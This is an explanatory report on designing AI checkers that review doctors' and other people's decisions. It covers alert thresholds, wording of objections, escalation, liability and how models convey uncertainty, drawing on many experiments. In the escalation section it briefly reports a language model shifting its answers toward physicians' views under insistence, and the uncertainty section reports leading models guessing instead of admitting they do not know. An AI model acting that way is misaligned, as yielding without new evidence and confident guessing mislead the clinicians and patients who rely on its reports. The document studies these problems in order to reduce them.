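Lowering the threshold for raising an objection reduces the number of faults the checker misses. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence* reviewed seven studies covering 447,676 screening examinations. It found that lowering the threshold of the AI system Transpara from 9 to 3 reduced false negatives from 0.12 to 0.02 percent but increased false alarms from 11 to 72 percent.

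A lower threshold for flagging also makes the checker's silence more persuasive. If the checker in the example flagged 98 percent of faults without becoming more accurate overall, it would also flag about 19 percent of sound cases. Only 1 in 20 flagged cases would be faulty, but so would only about 1 in 4,000 unflagged cases. People would have even less reason to search the unflagged cases, although those cases would contain fewer faults.

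Taib and colleagues recommend that vendors reduce missed cancers without adding marks. Their readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. Following this recommendation requires a more accurate AI, because lowering the threshold to catch more cancers also adds marks.

Replacing silence with an explicit all-clear seems to make things worse. Patterson and Kunar ran four experiments in which 152 people without medical training each looked for cancer in 300 mammograms, a tenth of which contained it. A program flagged two thirds of the cancers and a third of the healthy images. In two experiments, it displayed a message only on the images it flagged. In the other two, it also labelled the remaining images "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

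Patterson and Kunar found that participants missed the fewest cancers when the program displayed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the others. When it also labelled the others "Cancer Absent", participants missed more cancers and raised no fewer false alarms. They knew in advance what messages to expect, so an image without a message gave them the same information as one labelled "Cancer Absent", but the written label still appears to have been more persuasive. The study had no group without the program, and the program's d′ was only about 0.86, so participants might have done better still on their own.

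A checker can instead state what it did and did not examine. No warning about a drug dose could mean that the program compared the dose with the patient's kidney function and found it safe, or that it had no kidney results. The doctor should respond differently in each case but cannot tell them apart from the lack of a warning. The AI in Warren's screening study did not analyze earlier mammograms, so an unmarked area was no evidence about changes since the last visit. Likewise, a language model that reviews a contract could state that it checked the dates and definitions but not whether the terms comply with local law. None of the experiments described here tested such statements. Patterson and Kunar's results suggest that they should be specific and emphasize what was not examined, since people could easily take a routine list of completed checks as an all-clear.

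Graded alerts, which distinguish a probable fault from a possible one, have a mixed record. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from three alert levels over two. In one experiment, the extra level made pilots respond faster when the tracking task was easy and slower when it was hard. A checker that grades every case also gives sound cases a score instead of staying silent, and radiologists seem to find low scores reassuring.

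A newer approach grades how reliable the AI's own reading is. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on one such system for mammograms, presented in late 2026, with a negative predictive value of 94.6 percent, meaning that 94.6 percent of its all-clears proved correct. In ordinary screening, a program that cleared every woman would score above 99 percent, so the figure almost certainly comes from a group in which cancer was far more common. A radiologist cannot use it to judge how safe an all-clear would be in practice.

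The remaining option is to require people to complete a full search before they see any output. Kunar tested this with 20 people without medical training, who judged each mammogram before seeing the program's marks. They missed 21 percent of cancers, compared with 29 percent when the marks appeared with the image. The improvement came mainly from cancers for which the program had marked the wrong place. Searching first made no significant difference for cancers with no marks. When the program was right, people who searched first missed more cancers (11 percent, compared with 6 percent).

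One possible reason is that people search less carefully if they know that help is coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people covered less of an image in their first search when they expected CAD afterwards than when they had no CAD. Kunar considers the lower overall miss rate evidence against this objection. But Kunar's experiment had no group working entirely without CAD, and it showed no clear benefit for cancers with no marks, where a weaker first search would do the most harm.

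An instruction to search first is even weaker. Alberdi's readers were told to examine the films as usual before consulting the program, but they still found fewer of the unmarked cancers than the group without it. In another of Kunar's experiments, people saw the output only if they requested it, which they did for only 34 percent of images. They raised fewer false alarms than when the marks appeared automatically, but missed 32 percent of cancers instead of 26 percent.

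Whatever the checker's design, someone has to measure how often it misses a fault, because its users will seldom find out. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases is slow when missed faults are rare. At the rate in the example, a hospital would have to review about 9,400 cases to find ten missed faults. In an editorial on Taib's study, quoted by Hall, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients. If the correct answers are already known, such tests can reveal a rise in misses after a software update much sooner than waiting for patients to return with symptoms.

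## How a checker should express disagreement

When a checker objects, its wording affects how much of the judgment it leaves to the person. A checker disagrees with a person when the two have given different answers to the same question, though other comments can sound like disagreement too.

Suppose a 61-year-old man arrives at an emergency room with sudden chest pain. The doctor drafts a diagnosis of heart attack and plans to give a blood thinner, but has overlooked a nurse's note recording his blood pressure as 160/90 in his right arm and 118/70 in his left. A difference that large suggests an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. If he has one, a blood thinner could make the bleeding fatal.

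The checker disagrees with the doctor if its own diagnosis is a dissection. If the doctor cites the patient's relief after taking nitroglycerin and the checker replies that the drug can ease other kinds of chest pain too, it is criticizing a reason, and its diagnosis may still match the doctor's. If it asks whether an older record gives the blood pressure in both arms, it is requesting missing information. If it rates a heart attack as more likely than a dissection but recommends a scan before any blood thinner, it is raising an alternative worth considering. A doctor who mistakes criticism of one reason for disagreement might drop a correct diagnosis, so every comment should make clear whether the checker's diagnosis differs from the doctor's. The system in Everett's trial did this by listing points of agreement and disagreement.

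Requests for information can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Everyone received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, such as a deadline or a budget. People who had answered questions felt better understood, but spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged. They were most likely to accept an error when a question had covered that part of the decision. If a checker asks about the arm readings, a doctor might likewise assume that it has interpreted them correctly.

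### One objection in five forms

The table gives five ways to object to the draft diagnosis.

| Form | Wording | What the doctor still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Flat verdict | "This is an aortic dissection, not a heart attack." | Decide whether to believe it, or search the notes for the reason |
| Pointer to the finding | "Blood pressure is 160/90 in the right arm and 118/70 in the left." | Work out what the difference means and whether it changes the diagnosis |
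| Question | "If this is a heart attack, why is the pressure 42 points lower in the left arm?" | Find an explanation, or realize that there isn't a good one |
| Two ranked answers | "1. Aortic dissection, which would explain the arm readings. 2. Heart attack, which would explain the pain." | Compare the two and choose |
| Deliberate counter-argument | "The case against a heart attack is that the pain was worst at the start and the arm readings differ." | Judge an argument that the checker would have made against any diagnosis |

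Presenting advice differently does not necessarily help people judge it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four interfaces, from a single overall recommendation to one that added explanations and separate advice for each type of data. The share of cases in which people correctly followed or overrode the AI rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent. The richer interfaces changed how often people followed the AI but did not change how well they distinguished its correct advice from its mistakes. Across all four interfaces, people overrode correct advice in 20.8 percent of cases and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, so an override was about twice as likely to cause an error as to fix one.

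### Giving the answer or the evidence

A flat verdict is quick to read, but the doctor can judge it only by the checker's track record and their own first impression. It can also replace doubt with misplaced certainty. In the second experiment of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, access to AI advice lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points and sharply raised people's confidence. Good advice would not have lowered accuracy, so the result shows how a convincing wrong answer can affect people, not how verdicts affect them on average.

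Better evidence supports pointing to the finding. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge 40 factual claims. Participants could request advice in one of eight rhetorical styles. The baseline style, Oracle, gave the decisive fact and let readers draw the conclusion, although the paper describes it as a direct verdict. For the claim that the series *How I Met Your Mother* is set in Los Angeles, the decisive fact was that its characters live in Manhattan.

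Average accuracy rose from 56 percent before advice to 72 percent after it. The paper is inconsistent about which style of advice helped most, but Oracle was among the best. So was a style that linked the facts step by step, which raised accuracy by about 22 points. Even advice that mixed correct facts with absurd statements raised accuracy by 18 points. The advice seems to have helped mainly by supplying facts. However, a style that left out or distorted the key detail also raised accuracy by 13 points, perhaps because readers could infer that detail from the rest.

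Confidence rose under all eight styles, including three that did not significantly improve accuracy. Participants' favorite style, which surrounded the facts with distracting context, was one of those three. A vendor that chose wording by asking users what they liked could therefore choose badly. The comparison between styles is only suggestive, because each claim appeared in a single style and each style had five claims.

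A pointer also relies on the person knowing what the finding means. An experienced emergency doctor would probably think of a dissection on seeing the two readings, but a tired trainee might not. One sentence about what separates the two diagnoses would help the trainee without hiding the evidence from the experienced doctor. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested such explanations with 628 people in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Explaining how the AI's choice differed from the one a person would probably make improved people's own later decisions more than just justifying the AI's choice did, without reducing accuracy. If the doctor has already recorded a diagnosis, the software can use that instead of predicting one.

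### Questions that contain the evidence

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, asked 204 people to judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. Some had no help, some received explanations from an AI that was always right, and others saw the relevant information rephrased as a question. Those who saw questions detected flawed statements better than either other group. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, which describes the same project but reports 210 participants, adds that questions made people want more information before deciding.

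Testing people with an AI that is always right cannot show whether they would resist a misleading question. Also, the improvement was in detecting flawed statements, as one would expect if questions simply made people more suspicious of everything.

In the experiment by Sabouri and colleagues, by contrast, Socratic questions did not improve accuracy, and people took 18 seconds longer per claim than with Oracle. The content of the questions may explain the difference. For the claim that Phil Knight founded ASICS, people were advised to consider how Nike and ASICS are connected. Someone who doesn't know the connection learns little from that, whereas Danry's questions contained the information needed to judge the statement. A checker that asks the doctor about a 42-point difference between the arms points to the evidence, which makes its question more useful than "Have you considered everything?"

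A question can also hide the checker's disagreement. The doctor might take it as a request for information, answer it and move on. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, recommends questions to reduce over-reliance but warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them with actual users.

### Offering a second answer

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested ranked answers on the questions GPT-5-mini was least confident about. People without specialist training saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. On 122 test questions, their accuracy rose from 28.4 percent without help to 38.3 percent. GPT-5-mini alone scored 37.7 percent, a difference of less than one question.

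People gained 17.4 points on questions that the AI's own answer got right. On questions it got wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. They tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when it was correct. So a ranked pair may work much like a single verdict. If the checker lists dissection first and a heart attack second, the doctor may see the second answer as a formality.

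The second answer can also come from a different adviser. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) had people classify 20 film reviews as positive or negative with an AI that was right about 15 of them. Most of the 944 participants across two experiments also saw a further opinion on every review. Those who did followed the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Their accuracy did not improve significantly in either experiment, and in the second experiment it fell in two of the four groups that saw further opinions. Telling people that the further opinion came from another AI instead of a person made no significant difference.

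The advisers who disagreed with the AI most often did so on about 14 of the 20 reviews. The AI was wrong on only five, so at least nine of those disagreements must have been mistakes. But advisers who agreed with the AI on three quarters of the reviews also made people follow it less, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

In a third experiment, people saw the second opinion only if they asked for it. Among those who asked at least once, over-reliance fell and under-reliance did not rise, but only when the adviser usually agreed with the AI. People who ask for a second opinion may differ from those who don't, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups. Still, it suggests that a hospital should not run a second model on every case just to generate disagreement.

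### Arguing against the draft

A devil's advocate argues against a position regardless of whether it is right. Chiang, Lu and colleagues gave this role to GPT-3.5 in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024). 120 groups of two or three people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with recommendations from a separate AI that was right a little more than half the time. The devil's advocate challenged either the AI's recommendation or the group's majority view. It either posted three criticisms at the start or joined the discussion.

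Of the four versions, only the one that argued against the AI throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly six or seven percentage points. It only just reached significance (p = 0.047), and with four versions tested, chance could easily have produced one such result. Groups with this version performed best but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest.

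A devil's advocate may also help people who find it hard to speak up. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said of the AI's objections, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But others doubted it was worth the effort, and participants described its effect on final decisions as subtle.

The main problem with using this form in a checker is that it produces an objection whether the draft is right or wrong, so the doctor can learn only from the argument itself, not from the fact that the checker objected. A doctor who knows that the checker objects to every diagnosis has good reason to skim its objections, including the one about the arm readings. Deliberate counter-arguments therefore suit a few major decisions better than routine checking, and the software should label them as deliberate.

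Discussion lets people question the AI's reasons as well as hear them. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) tested this with 153 people who predicted whether applicants would get into graduate school. In one group, people and the AI compared their views on each part of an application and discussed the differences, and both could revise their opinions. Another group saw the AI's prediction with an ordinary explanation. Fifteen of the 48 people in the discussion group noticed biases in the AI, such as counting an applicant's Asian origin against them.

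| | Discussion | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 47% | 65% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 32% | 29% |
| Median time per decision | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |

The AI was right only half the time, which favors any design that makes people more skeptical. If people followed and rejected advice at the same rates, the advantage of discussion would shrink as the AI improved and disappear at an accuracy of about 86 percent. Those rates would probably change with a better AI, and the researchers caution against assuming that the result would carry over. But a method that takes seven times as long needs a larger benefit than this to be worth using on every case.

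For the doctor with the chest pain patient, the best-supported form of objection gives the checker's answer, the two arm readings, and a sentence on why they matter. The doctor can then check the evidence in seconds. No experiment described here compared all five forms on the same cases, so this recommendation combines results from quite different tasks.

### When to escalate and when to yield

On January 13, 1982, Air Florida Flight 90 took off from Washington, DC, during a snowstorm. Ice had blocked sensors in the engines, so the instruments showed more thrust than the engines were producing. The first officer said several times during the takeoff run that something did not seem right. The captain replied that the readings were fine, and the first officer never said they should stop. The plane hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, and 78 people died.

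Airlines now train junior crew members to make their objections progressively more explicit. A common sequence is probe, alert, challenge, emergency (PACE). Applied to the chest pain patient, it might go as follows:

1. **Probe:** the checker asks whether the doctor has seen the blood pressure in both arms.
2. **Alert:** it warns that the difference may mean a dissection, which would make a blood thinner dangerous.
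3. **Challenge:** it asks the doctor to hold the blood thinner until a scan has ruled out a dissection.
4. **Emergency:** the software notifies a senior doctor before the nurse gives the drug.

A checker cannot take the controls, as a first officer may ultimately have to, so its final step should be to bring in someone else. First officers tend to start with hints because the captain outranks them, but that is no reason for software to do the same. If a doctor is about to order a drug the checker disagrees with, the checker should start with an alert rather than a hint.

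Escalation makes sense if the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse, and the doctor has not addressed the finding. The checker should yield once the doctor gives an explanation that fits the finding, or if a mistake would be easy to correct later. A checker that escalated every objection would soon cause alert fatigue.

If the doctor disagrees, the checker should change its answer only in response to new evidence or a better argument. Suppose it put the chance of a dissection at 10 percent before considering the arm readings, and such readings are ten times as likely with a dissection as without one. The readings raise its estimate to about 53 percent. If the doctor then finds an old record showing that a narrowed artery in the left arm has caused the same difference for years, the readings are no longer evidence of a dissection, and the estimate should return to about 10 percent. If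 the doctor only repeats that the patient is having a heart attack, the estimate should stay at about 53 percent.

The doctor's original diagnosis is evidence, because it is another opinion on the same case, but it counts only once, however often the doctor repeats it. Likewise, repeating an objection gives the doctor no new reason to believe it, though the checker may need to remind a doctor who never read it. A language model may still change its answer because the doctor insists, much as GPT-4's analyses seem to have drifted towards the physicians' answers in Everett's trial. The software can make this easier to notice by keeping the original objection on the screen and requiring the checker to name the fact or argument that changed its answer.

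### What it costs to overrule the checker

A doctor who overrules a checker has to spend time justifying the decision and may face greater legal risk. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) describes simulated malpractice cases from research led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged, 72.9 percent of mock jurors sided with the patient, and 78.7 percent did so when the radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged. Jurors sided with the patient less often if the AI had missed the problem too.

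Every radiologist in these cases was wrong. Doctors who correctly overrule an AI rarely end up in court over it, so nobody there compares correct overrulings with mistaken ones. If 15 percent of flags are right, as in the earlier example, a doctor who dismissed 100 of them would get no credit for the 85 correct dismissals, but any of the other 15 could lead to a lawsuit. Ordering another test for all 100 patients would be safer for the doctor. Bernstein warns of this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and worries patients.

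Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce the doctor's legal risk, although doctors may not have time for it. In November, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products harm patients.

Changing who bears responsibility could affect how doctors respond to disagreement. In an online experiment, Liu and Wu (*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, 2026) randomly assigned physicians to four groups and analyzed results from 96 of them, 24 per group. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their answers if it disagreed. One group learned that physicians had full responsibility, and another that they shared it equally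 with the AI's developers. A third saw a reminder about responsibility specifically when the AI disagreed with them (the "dynamic" structure), and a control group had no such arrangement.

| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The dynamic group was 12.5 points more accurate than the control group (95 percent confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Full responsibility made no significant difference, which fits the finding that imposed accountability did not help professional pilots. The equal responsibility group was less accurate, though not significantly, and its confidence matched its accuracy significantly less well.

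The groups were small, and the physicians knew what responsibility they had. It is also hard to explain why only the dynamic group became more accurate, since physicians in the equal and dynamic groups revised their answers at similar rates, and more often than the others. Liu and Wu based the cases on licensing exam questions, most of which a strong model should get right, so more revision ought to have helped both groups. A hospital should therefore repeat the experiment before redesigning its workflow around the result. Liu and Wu also note that such reminders could lose their effect as doctors get used to them.

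Logging objections could push doctors to comply for the same reason the mock trials do. A doctor who knows the software permanently records "possible aortic dissection" may order a scan even after finding a good explanation for the arm readings. This would look like successful checking in the hospital's statistics, although the doctor's judgment would no longer affect the result.

The hospital still needs the log to count how often doctors overrule correct objections or give in to wrong ones, and the checker's developers need it to find out which objections waste doctors' time. The log can also protect doctors, because it is the natural source for the error rate that made jurors more lenient. To protect them, it has to include objections that proved wrong and cases in which a doctor followed the checker and harmed a patient, because a log of only overruled warnings would make every doctor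 in it look reckless.

The log should also let the doctor record a brief reason for overruling the checker, such as "old record shows the same difference between arms." This shows that the doctor considered the objection and gives reviewers something to evaluate besides the outcome. Hospitals can keep reviews of the log separate from discipline. In the United States, federal law shields some safety review records from use in lawsuits, but this protection does not cover the patient's medical record, so a hospital has to decide where to store objections before it starts collecting them.

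## How a checker should express uncertainty

A checker that is right 80 percent of the time and labels every answer "80% sure" is calibrated, because its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that prove right. But the figure doesn't help a doctor decide which answers to doubt. For that, the checker's confidence must be informative, meaning higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones.

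Suppose two checkers are each right on 80 percent of 1,000 answers. The first gives 80 percent confidence on every answer, while the second gives 90 percent on 800 answers and 40 percent on the other 200. If the second checker's figures are calibrated, 80 of its confident answers and 120 of its doubtful ones are wrong. A doctor with time to check 200 answers could check the doubtful ones and cover 120 of the 200 errors. With the first checker, 200 checks would cover only about 40 errors.

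Confidence can also be informative without being calibrated. A checker that reported 99 percent confidence in every right answer and 95 percent in every wrong one would be far too confident, yet a doctor who learned the pattern could catch every error. Calibration is still useful because it lets doctors compare the checker's chance of being right with their own.

### What the uncertainty is about

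A checker may be unsure for several reasons whether the chest pain patient has an aortic dissection, and the doctor should respond differently to each.

| What is uncertain | Example | What the doctor can do |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | The chart is complete, but the findings fit both a dissection and a heart attack | Order a test that separates the two, or ask a colleague |
| The facts of the case | The chart gives blood pressure for only one arm | Measure the other arm and run the checker again |
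| Whether the checker works on such cases | The patient is 12, and the developers tested the checker only on adults | Disregard the stated confidence and call a specialist |

A bare "60% sure" doesn't show these differences. Missing information is often the easiest problem to fix, but language models seldom ask for it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out from 24 similar ones. As the descriptions went from very specific to vague, the error rate rose from 0 to 77 percent. The models' uncertainty, which the researchers asked for separately, also rose. But with the original instructions, the models asked for clarification only 3.5 percent (GPT-4.1) to 16.7 percent (GPT-5) of the time.

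The models' uncertainty did not rise with every kind of difficulty. When the researchers added pieces that closely resembled the right one, errors rose from 19 to 50 percent, but the models' uncertainty barely changed because they often became confident in a look-alike. A patient unlike those in the checker's tests could cause the same problem, so a warning about such a patient should not depend on the model. Ordinary software can compare the patient's age or the scanner's make with a list of those the developers tested.

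### Whether models can tell when they are wrong

The argument that expressing uncertainty prevents deference depends on four steps: the model identifies answers that are likely to be wrong, it flags them, the user understands the warning, and the user then checks those answers. Each step may work only part of the time, and the losses compound. If each step succeeded for 70 percent of the errors that reached it, users would check only 24 percent of all errors.

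How well models can identify their own errors depends on the task. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect. In the puzzle, the uncertainty of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 predicted their errors with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.66.

Models express uncertainty better on factual questions, at least when asked for their confidence. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared the wording of models' answers with percentages the models gave on request. On two of three question sets, the ordinary wording of GPT-5-mini's answers hardly separated right from wrong, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.57, while its percentages scored 0.74 and 0.79. The model therefore had useful information about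 its errors that its normal answers left out. GPT-5-mini is well behind current models, which may be better at this.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know, among the factual questions it fails to answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

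Two models can answer the same share of questions correctly and still give readers wrong answers at very different rates. Suppose each answers 60 percent of questions correctly. If one guesses wrong on 59 percent of the rest and declines the others, about 28 percent of the answers it gives are wrong. That share falls below 3 percent for a model that guesses wrong on only 4 percent of the rest.

Knowing more does not stop a model from guessing, since GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the same test. A low rate also does not show that a model knows much. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' ranking in September 2026 was 1 percent, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

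The rate also does not show whether a model fails to recognize that it is guessing or recognizes it and answers anyway. Grading that rewards right answers without penalizing wrong ones encourages the second kind of guessing, as Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out when it introduced the test.

Vendors can reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. But an update can also increase guessing. Gemini 4 Carbon is newer than Argon and better at coding, but it guesses more (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). A hospital should therefore measure the guessing rate in its regular tests of its checker, because a test of general knowledge may not predict how a model behaves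 with patient records.

### What readers make of a hedge

Poelitz and colleagues, citing *What large language models know and what people think they know* by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), point out that even well-calibrated estimates need to be communicated effectively. In their own experiment, they showed 41 people GPT-4.1's original messages about its puzzle moves, but not the pieces it had placed. On average, people put the chance that a move was right at 78 percent, but only 36 percent of the moves were right.

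Hedges also work differently across languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese. Participants saw difficult geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. They relied on strongly confident openings 66 percent of the time in English, 55 percent in French, 62 percent in German and 79 percent in Japanese.

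People also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues suggest that hedges are so common in Japanese that they work less well as warnings. Hiding the answers probably exaggerated the effect of wording, because people had nothing else to go on. Still, a vendor that has tested a warning in English cannot assume that a translation will work as well. Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones, so a checker that leaves out its doubts will usually seem confident.

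Some people doubt that a hedge reflects real uncertainty. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 186 people why an AI had expressed uncertainty about medical questions. Just over half thought it had been unable to answer properly, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding liability or that its developers had programmed it not to give medical advice. If a checker added a disclaimer to every answer, more people would probably attribute the disclaimer to liability or programming, and they would be right.

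### An early success for "I'm not sure, but"

Those 186 people were among the 404 participants in an experiment by Kim and colleagues. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most also saw AI answers based on those Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave in July 2023. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on exactly half. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Another group saw impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

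| Group | Agreed with the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly raised accuracy, by about nine points. The impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so they contained no information about which answers were wrong. The hedges probably helped by encouraging people to check. People who saw first-person hedges reported searching the internet for 34 percent of hedged answers and 23 percent of the others. They were almost as accurate on answers without hedges (73.6 percent) as on answers with them (75.7 percent), which suggests that the hedges made people more careful with all of the system's answers.

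This supports the claim that users respond to uncertainty by checking, but the conditions were favorable. People could look up the answers, and the AI was wrong half the time, so there were many errors to find. Even so, the hedges only brought accuracy back to about the level people reached without AI. They also made people less willing to use the system in future, which could be a drawback if the AI were more accurate than its users.

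Checking helps only if the person can do better than the AI on the cases in doubt. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people relied more on an AI's recommendations when it displayed high confidence. People's decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence.

### Hedges on the wrong answers

Poelitz and colleagues tested the effect of hedges that depend on the model's own uncertainty. They showed 210 people recorded moves from the puzzle and asked whether they would accept each move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction.

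One group saw the AI's original messages, and a second saw messages that also described exactly which piece it had placed. For a third group, the researchers used the correct answers to add hedges to about half of the AI's wrong moves and none of its right ones. A fourth group saw hedges whenever GPT-4.1's uncertainty exceeded a fixed level.

| Message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
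|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With exact description | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, plus hedges on real errors only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, plus the model's own hedges | 60.1% | 50.2% |

When the researchers marked errors with hedges, people accepted 34 percent of them, compared with 59 percent when they saw the description alone. People who saw these hedges judged the moves about as well as a group that could see the board. Perfectly placed hedges are therefore effective, but placing them perfectly requires already knowing the answers.

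The model's own hedges lowered acceptance of the errors they marked from 57 to 41 percent, but they also lowered acceptance of the correct moves they marked from 87 to 49 percent. Acceptance of errors without a hedge rose from 56 to 62 percent, perhaps because the missing hedge reassured people. None of the changes that the researchers tested for the model's own hedges was statistically significant, and the drop from 87 to 49 percent rests on only 13 moves. Still, the model's hedges did not produce the improvement that perfect hedges did.

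The reason is that GPT-4.1 could not identify its errors on these moves. Its AUROC was 0.5, the same as chance. Of its 42 hedges, 29 (69 percent) were on wrong moves. Since about 64 percent of all its moves were wrong, hedging at random would have done nearly as well.

A short formula shows why no wording can make up for this. Suppose that readers' acceptance of an answer depends only on whether it has a hedge. Then the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones is:

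gap = (acceptance without a hedge − acceptance with a hedge) × (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged)

Better wording can make people take hedges more seriously. But if the model hedges equally often on right and wrong answers, people can't use its hedges to tell which answers to reject.

Suppose a person accepts 80 percent of answers without a hedge and 40 percent of answers with one. If the checker hedges on every wrong answer and no right ones, the person's acceptance rate is 40 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If it hedges on 60 percent of wrong answers and 45 percent of right ones, which is close to what Poelitz and colleagues found was possible with the models' own uncertainty, the difference is only six points.

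If that weaker checker is right 85 percent of the time, its hedges lead the person to reject 36 more wrong answers per 1,000, but also 153 more right ones. If rejecting an answer means running a quick, reliable test, the person runs about five tests for each error found, compared with about seven if they tested answers at random. If the person instead returns to their own first answer, the hedges will usually do more harm than good, since people already reject much of the good advice they receive.

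The exact description in the puzzle messages lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without changing acceptance of right ones, and it required no self-knowledge from the model. A checker whose confidence is uninformative should therefore focus more on showing what it found than on describing its doubts.

### Words, numbers, lists and refusals

A checker with informative confidence still needs a way to express it. The table compares five common forms.

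| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Probably a dissection" | People disagree about what "probably" means |
| Percentage | "Dissection, 53%" | It can look more exact than it is |
| Range | "The dose should be 40 to 60 mg" | It works only for quantities |
| Set of possible answers | "Dissection or heart attack" | People may favor whichever comes first |
| Abstention | "I can't answer this" | It gives the person nothing to evaluate |

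Verbal hedges are easy to read but vague. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 human ratings of how much confidence various hedges conveyed. They kept only 12,762, discarding those that were far from the typical ratings of people who had followed the instructions carefully. Some of the discarded ratings were probably careless, but the large number discarded suggests that people also disagreed about what the hedges meant.

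Percentages are more precise than words, but Kim and colleagues note that even experts often misinterpret numerical uncertainty. The numbers can also be badly calibrated. On the two question sets where GPT-5-mini's percentages were much more informative than its wording, the percentages differed from its actual accuracy by an average of about 32 points, compared with 25 and 29 for the wording.

Developers can correct such errors by comparing stated confidence with results on past cases. If answers marked "90%" have been right only 70 percent of the time, the software can display 70 percent. But this correction alone does not make the confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the puzzle study, GPT-4.1 assigned its choices an average probability of 97 percent, but only 53 percent were right. A standard correction lowered the average to 53 percent, but the AUROC fell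 from 0.64 to 0.62.

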